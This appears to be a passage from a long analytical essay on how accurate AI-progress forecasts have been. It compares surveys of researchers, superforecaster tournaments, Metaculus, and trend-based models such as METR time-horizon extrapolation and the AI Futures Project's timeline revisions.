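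Levermore tested this by randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks, which produced a much worse score of 0.31. But he did so only once and got an unlucky draw. The average score over all possible reassignments of his rounded probabilities would be about 0.27. The respondents did better than that, so the order of their dates contained some information, but confident misses such as *Angry Birds* cancelled most of the benefit.

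His method has weaknesses, most of which he acknowledges. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, so a task given a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten counted as 10% at five and a half years. The rounding doesn't matter much, since drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives a score of about 0.22.

Levermore's judgements about what AI had achieved matter more. His 90% range for the number of completed tasks was 7 to 15, and if the true number was near 15, the forecasts were clearly too late. He decided, for instance, that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks, although ChatGPT had been out for three months. Another judge might well have disagreed. Laboratories may also have been able to do things they hadn't disclosed, which would also mean that the forecasts were too late.

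The sample is also small. Three successes among the seven tasks in the 50–89% group are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 80%. The 32 tasks are not independent either, because one advance in language models can complete several of them at once.

Many more of the forecasts can be tested in 2026. For 28 of the 32 tasks, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of success within ten years, which have now passed. Levermore also had to leave out everyone who was asked for probabilities by a given year, because the earliest of those deadlines was ten years after the survey.

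His judgment that AI had not achieved a task now looks doubtful in at least one case. In 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of generating and proving top mathematical theorems by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of more than 260 mathematicians, mentions an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, announced in September 2026. If the proof holds up and counts as a top theorem, AI reached the milestone about forty years before the 50% date. A single event given a 10% chance can happen without discrediting the forecaster. It would be more worrying if this happened with many unrelated long-range forecasts.

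Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than the 2016 respondents expected. They gave even odds that AI could do it as well as people by about early 2022. Levermore judged in 2023 that it could not, and Grace and colleagues list laundry among the tasks that researchers surveyed later that year still expected AI to master within ten years.

Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. The HLMI question also covers every task at once, so the date depends on the hardest one. A group could be right about the average task and still be wrong by decades about the hardest.

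### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2023 and about 90% in 2024 did not take part. In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI's risks and may never have opened the survey. Those researchers would have answered differently, so the results may describe the people who found the subject interesting.

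In her 2025 reply, Grace first defends the response rate. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts' response rate was about as high as could be expected, but not that the people who didn't respond agree with those who did, since the two groups could differ in every large survey.

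Her evidence about people who opened the survey is better. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out had held the same extreme view, the medians would hardly have moved. But the 85% who never began could move the median almost anywhere if most of them disagreed with the respondents.

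For that larger group, Grace relies on indirect evidence. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about it. This is good evidence against the claim that worried researchers inflated the risk figure, but weaker evidence that the HLMI dates are unbiased. Those dates could still be skewed because, for example, researchers who think human-level AI is too remote to be worth discussing might skip a survey about the future.

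Some people decline to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace doubts that this is common enough to matter much, but twelve volunteers out of many thousands are weak evidence either way.

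The biases that AI Impacts could measure suggest that its HLMI date is, if anything, later than the one the whole field would give. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expect HLMI sooner, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of invitees.

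Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, according to Portfolio.hu, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Their views seem to differ from those of other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Company staff differ even more from the public than from other researchers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

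Adding more company researchers would make the survey more representative, but not necessarily more accurate. Company researchers, like the AGI researchers in the older collection, may have chosen their work because they already expected rapid progress.

Smaller polls show that forecasts depend heavily on who is asked and how HLMI is defined. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including people who had attended conferences on AGI. They used a less demanding definition than AI Impacts did, and their median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. That was earlier than the first AI Impacts survey's estimate of 2061, as one would expect from a lower standard and a group with a particular interest in AGI.

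In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five. Just over half of the respondents thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 22.3% said AGI already exists. The margin of error on that last figure is about eight percentage points even if the sample was random, but researchers given the same definition still disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived.

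## Do trained forecasters predict AI better than AI experts?

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most AI researchers have no scored forecasting record, but superforecasters earned theirs mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts the same questions. On the questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

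### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to these subjects. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and that it is hard to find early events that can stand in for long-run outcomes.

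For its long-run questions, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve until 2100. But someone with good grounds for thinking everyone else is wrong has no financial reason to say so. The institute also gave prizes for written arguments, to encourage participants to improve each other's forecasts. Participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their own forecasts and reasoning.

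Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, found that the spread of superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two changes of mind could explain the growth.

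The institute needed resolution criteria for AGI, so in one question it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by a given year that AGI exists. In another, it asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify it as an AI, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

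| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question.

Other practised forecasters disagreed sharply with these superforecasters, so a good forecasting record clearly doesn't lead people to one view about AGI. When the tournament closed, Metaculus users gave even odds of "weak" AGI by 2028 and of "strong" AGI by 2040. Hadshar judges the tournament's advanced AI harder to achieve than weak AGI and easier than strong AGI, so a comparable Metaculus date would have fallen between 2028 and 2040, while the superforecasters said 2060. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023, using a definition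 based on a conversation test.

Superforecasters' long-range answers also changed with how the question was asked, much as AI researchers' answers do. In the tournament they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a later survey they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey's more demanding definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or cause a comparable transformation, may explain the difference. The definition can't explain why about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070 while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The institute offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, so participants may have put less thought into it.

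### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored an average of 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

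Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. It is therefore better to use the group's median than the opinion of one impressive forecaster, and to compare such forecasts with an extension of the current trend.

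The institute highlights four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth concerns a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table treats each as a yes/no question that resolved "yes", so the squared gap is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the group gave to what happened.

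| Question | Experts | Squared gap | Superforecasters | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Brier score | | 0.58 | | 0.82 |

Both scores are much worse than 0.33, which is a fairer standard here than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Participants forecast benchmark scores and a date, and the institute seems to report the chance they gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, that chance is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the square of its distance from 1 averages one third.

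The institute also presents these four questions because their outcomes were surprising, and any forecaster will look bad on questions chosen that way. The four questions therefore can't be used to estimate how well either group predicts AI in general.

The two groups' forecasts on the four questions can still be compared. Experts gave each outcome a probability two to four times as high as superforecasters did. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the questions were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, the factor is only about three.

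Apart from any advantage in knowledge, the experts may have done better on AI because they expected their own field to advance quickly. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, which made them less accurate. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Optimism that helped experts on AI but hurt them on climate technology would also fit the near-tie between the two groups overall.

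### A monthly panel of experts

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Comparing their forecasts with what happens should eventually show who predicts AI well, and the first results won't take decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' forecasts about AGI from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the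 median expert expects that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is probably in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people. It is still well after 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, even though HLMI also covers physical work. Requiring a commercial product and the agreement of a majority of experts could explain some of the difference.

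Superforecasters on the panel put AGI slightly earlier than the experts, in 2047. They also expected that by 2028 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this task length as a system's "time horizon". In 2022, superforecasters' timelines had been 14 years longer than experts'. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and many of the people differ, but superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did over the panel's first nine months. They may have started with worse forecasts and corrected them faster.

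One of the panel's most quoted results was misleading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its first three waves, originally reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into weeks. But the institute had asked respondents what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of progress at the end of 2030.

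The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but answer 23% because he expects 23% of his colleagues to call it rapid.

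Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the wording that month. It had asked about the panel's future verdict because it wanted a question it could score even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. It maintained that the error had no large effect on its main findings. But at least one respondent said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell from the 23% what the experts believed. Although the AGI question also depends on a vote by panellists, the institute asked for a probability there, so the 80% can be read as one.

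### What the panel got wrong

Several of the panel's short-term forecasts have already turned out too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

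A commenter on that post noted that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecast was wrong regardless of the set's size, but five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so the result gives only a rough idea of how far experts underestimated AI's programming ability.

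AI also came close to the panel's year-end forecasts for METR's time horizon within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was one and a half hours. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel expected it to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes.

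In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Benjamin Todd (October 2026) judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most panellists' forecasts were lower. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others' forecasts were too slow, but he also reports his own misses. In one, he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems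 by December 2027. The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 would meet that standard if mathematicians validate it.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved) and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. It was too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Todd's later forecast for FrontierMath was only 32%, for a date a full year after theirs. An OpenAI model had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow such news closely. Up-to-date knowledge of AI may matter more for these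 questions than academic expertise or a general forecasting record.

### Metaculus

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, according to a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy who examined AI questions from a tournament with cash prizes. The users overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of published research, and to a lesser extent overestimated economic indicators. Their forecasts on AI were clearly better than chance but worse than the average for all questions on the site. The researcher warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

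Metaculus's AGI dates have moved in both directions. The median for strong AGI fell from 2040 in October 2022 to around 2031 at the end of 2024, then rose to about 2033 by early 2026. In late July 2026, it was October 2032. The weak AGI date was August 2028 that July, almost the same as in October 2022, despite nearly four years of rapid progress on benchmarks.

It is mildly reassuring that the forecast date has moved both earlier and later, because a run of ever-earlier dates would suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly. But a forecast can also move back and forth around the wrong year, so this is only weak evidence that 2032 is right.

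### Why skill at geopolitics may not carry over

Researchers have shown that superforecasters predict well over short periods. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is a large advantage, but the panel's AGI date is more than two decades away. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters are accurate on technical subjects, long-range questions or events unlike any in the past.

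Forecasting geopolitics may also teach a habit that causes errors in forecasting AI. Most governments survive the year and most borders stay where they are, so a forecaster does well by starting from the status quo and giving dramatic change a low probability. But AI benchmark scores can grow exponentially. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% at the end of two years. If the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. Todd blames some of his own errors on this mistake. He also says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often predicted a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

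Superforecasters didn't choose a career in AI, so they may be less prone to the field's groupthink than experts are. But on the questions scored so far, experts were too pessimistic about AI, so this possible advantage matters less than it would if they had been too optimistic.

The election forecaster Nate Silver offers a small example of how general forecasting skill can fail on questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. By July 2026, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own set of questions. Human professionals still scored slightly higher in a Metaculus contest that summer, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026)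 found that the difference was far from statistically significant. Cowen's guess was much closer, but one guess from each man is too little to establish a track record.

Being good at one kind of forecasting question doesn't guarantee being good at another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems as forecasters in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (how one event would change the chance of another) than on ordinary ones. People may generalise better than those systems did.

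### What a missed benchmark implies about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may also have predicted AGI too late, depending on why they were wrong about the benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2022 that AI would master a certain benchmark in 2030 and that AGI would arrive in 2050. AI then masters the benchmark in 2026, after four years instead of eight.

If she misjudged the pace of the whole field by the same factor, AGI will take 14 years instead of 28 and arrive in 2036. If she misjudged only the first stage and the rest still takes 20 years, it will arrive in 2046. If the benchmark needed less general ability than she thought, her date of 2050 may not need to change.

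The evidence doesn't settle which of these explanations is closest to the truth. Revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, and the share of work tasks done with AI's help reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, whereas most panellists had expected 4%. Both suggest that forecasters' errors weren't limited to benchmarks. But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Forecasters seem justified in moving their dates somewhat earlier, but if they halved the time left before every predicted event because of benchmark results, they would be assuming that the first explanation is correct.

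The next large group of tournament questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030. If he has affirmed AGI by then, the AI experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the experts will have given the actual outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%, a difference too small to show which group understood AI better.

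## Do trends and models predict AI better than opinion does?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend. To extend a trend to AGI, however, modellers have to decide what level counts as AGI, and they do so largely by judgement. Stating this judgement as a number makes it easier to inspect, but the models' predicted dates have still moved by years at a time.

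### Computing power and the human brain

The oldest method is to estimate from the brain how much computing power AGI would need, and then project when that much will be available. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a short history of these forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later cofounded the AI company DeepMind, each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

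These forecasts compared computers with a working brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy instead estimated the computing power needed to train a system as capable as a brain. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing, so she converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. Modellers call the total "effective compute". Her median date was 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

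Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires to within a factor of a thousand, but an error that large shifts the forecast by only a few years if effective compute grows quickly. If AGI is estimated to need a million times today's effective compute, which grows tenfold every year, it should arrive in six years, or nine if the true requirement is a thousand times higher. If effective compute only doubles every year, those figures become about 20 and 30 years.

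Errors about growth can matter as much. Tom Davidson's model, which also included AI speeding up AI research, gave 2040 with his settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by Epoch AI, gives 2034.

The AI Futures Project thinks this family of forecasts has a "surprisingly good track record", because the early ones hold up better than what most people would probably have predicted at the time. But AGI hasn't arrived, so this judgment compares old forecasts with current ones. Moravec's first predicted date was wrong, and predictions of the late 2020s could be wrong too.

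### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

More recent forecasting models use METR's time horizon instead of comparisons with the brain. They usually use the 50% horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated this at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025.

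A working month is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long as 320 minutes, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach it. METR gave three doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The first row of the table shows when the horizon would reach one working month at each rate.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
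|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 320 minutes, November 2025 | 5.0 | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 80% success: 27 minutes, November 2025 | 8.5 | December 2027 | December 2028 | June 2030 |
| 80% success: 186 minutes, May 2026 | 5.8 | October 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |

The dates in the first row are 17 months apart, although they all come from one series of measurements. The recent trend deserves more weight if 2024 brought a lasting change than if it began a temporary burst, but the measurements alone don't show which happened.

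An assistant that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a worker. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes. METR used a slightly earlier version of its tests for this figure, and had put the 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. If both horizons double equally fast, requiring 80% success delays the date when the horizon reaches a working month by 10 to 23 months. The third row starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for a newer Anthropic model in May 2026. Less than six months of new data made the 80% dates two months to a year earlier.

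METR can't yet check most of this extrapolation, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and 3.4 of the five doublings fall between 16 and 167 hours. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper limit of METR's estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

The tasks also have clear instructions and results that METR can score. A month of real work includes finding out what a client wants and noticing that the goal has changed. An AI system might handle month-long programming tasks and still do badly at these things, and we can't tell from the trend how badly. Reaching a one-month horizon also wouldn't mean that AI had reached AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that they don't know which horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

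### A model in which AI speeds up AI research

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this month-by-month scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the coauthor Eli Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true. The authors' median dates were later than the scenario's. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which another coauthor wrote.

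The group's December 2025 model has three stages. It starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire programming staff, which the group calls an Automated Coder. The projected time horizon grows more slowly if growth in chips, investment or staff slows, and faster as AI speeds up research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

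The second stage covers "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself. The authors run all three stages many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the results range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades. They say only some of these values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

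One guess can outweigh almost everything else. Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40. The total time for infinitely many doublings is also finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon would therefore pass a month, a year and a century within 40 months, and it would hardly matter which of them an Automated Coder needed. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 80 months. The blogger titotal argued at length that the accelerating curve in the 2025 model had little justification. The modellers reply that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must go to infinity at some point, and that anyone who disagrees can switch the assumption off. This is a reason to expect the curve to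 bend eventually, but not to think that it has already started bending or that the figure should be 10% rather than 2%.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues largely accepted the criticism. They listed disagreement about the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons and turned to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling took five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

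However, the uplift in August 2026 was uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey. If Kokotajlo's other estimates are kept, a starting uplift of 1.2 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

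Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but he had guessed the important numbers for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing these numbers, but acknowledge that they may still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### Four revisions in nineteen months

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
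|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 (Automated Coder) | 2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | by the end of 2028 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | about 2030 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |

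The events differ, so not all the rows are directly comparable. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, and the Superhuman AI Researcher comes later than either. The change in November was therefore larger than the difference between the dates.

The December 2025 revision was mostly a correction to the model, which now gave 2032 for a superhuman coder instead of 2027 or 2028. The forecasters decided they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and they say this changed their views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo also thought events were moving "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

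Evidence played a larger part in the April revision. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The August revision moved dates only slightly, and from then on the forecasts explicitly assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

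The November revision followed a report by METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

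From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (Adding 1 to 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same figure.) By that measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The authors now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

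They accept that the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why. They still used it to get a median of February 2027, by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. That result deserves little trust. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs had reached an effect of 1.7, and those runs happened to combine the most aggressive guesses. If the model failed because it leaves something out, they matched the estimate for the wrong reason, and their later predictions may be wrong. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so they don't independently confirm one another.

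METR's estimate is uncertain too, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, its effect is then about 1.3 instead of 1.7. That is near the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, which was 1.15 to 1.3 according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

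Large revisions can come from a forecaster who responds to evidence or from one whose earlier probabilities were bad. Calibration gives a rough test of how suspicious a revision is. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each, about 10 of them will happen. At most about 20 of them can ever reach 50%, because if 30 did, about 15 would have to happen.

In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. He can't have given much more than that to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, which he now thinks is more likely than not. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a probability of about 10% should later rise above 50% at most about one time in five. One such jump is unremarkable, especially as the forecasts now exclude deliberate slowdowns, but a second or third would suggest his probabilities had been too confident.

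The blogger thezvi complains instead that the group reacted too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months and that forecasters should have revised their predictions then. He agrees with the direction of the revision, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

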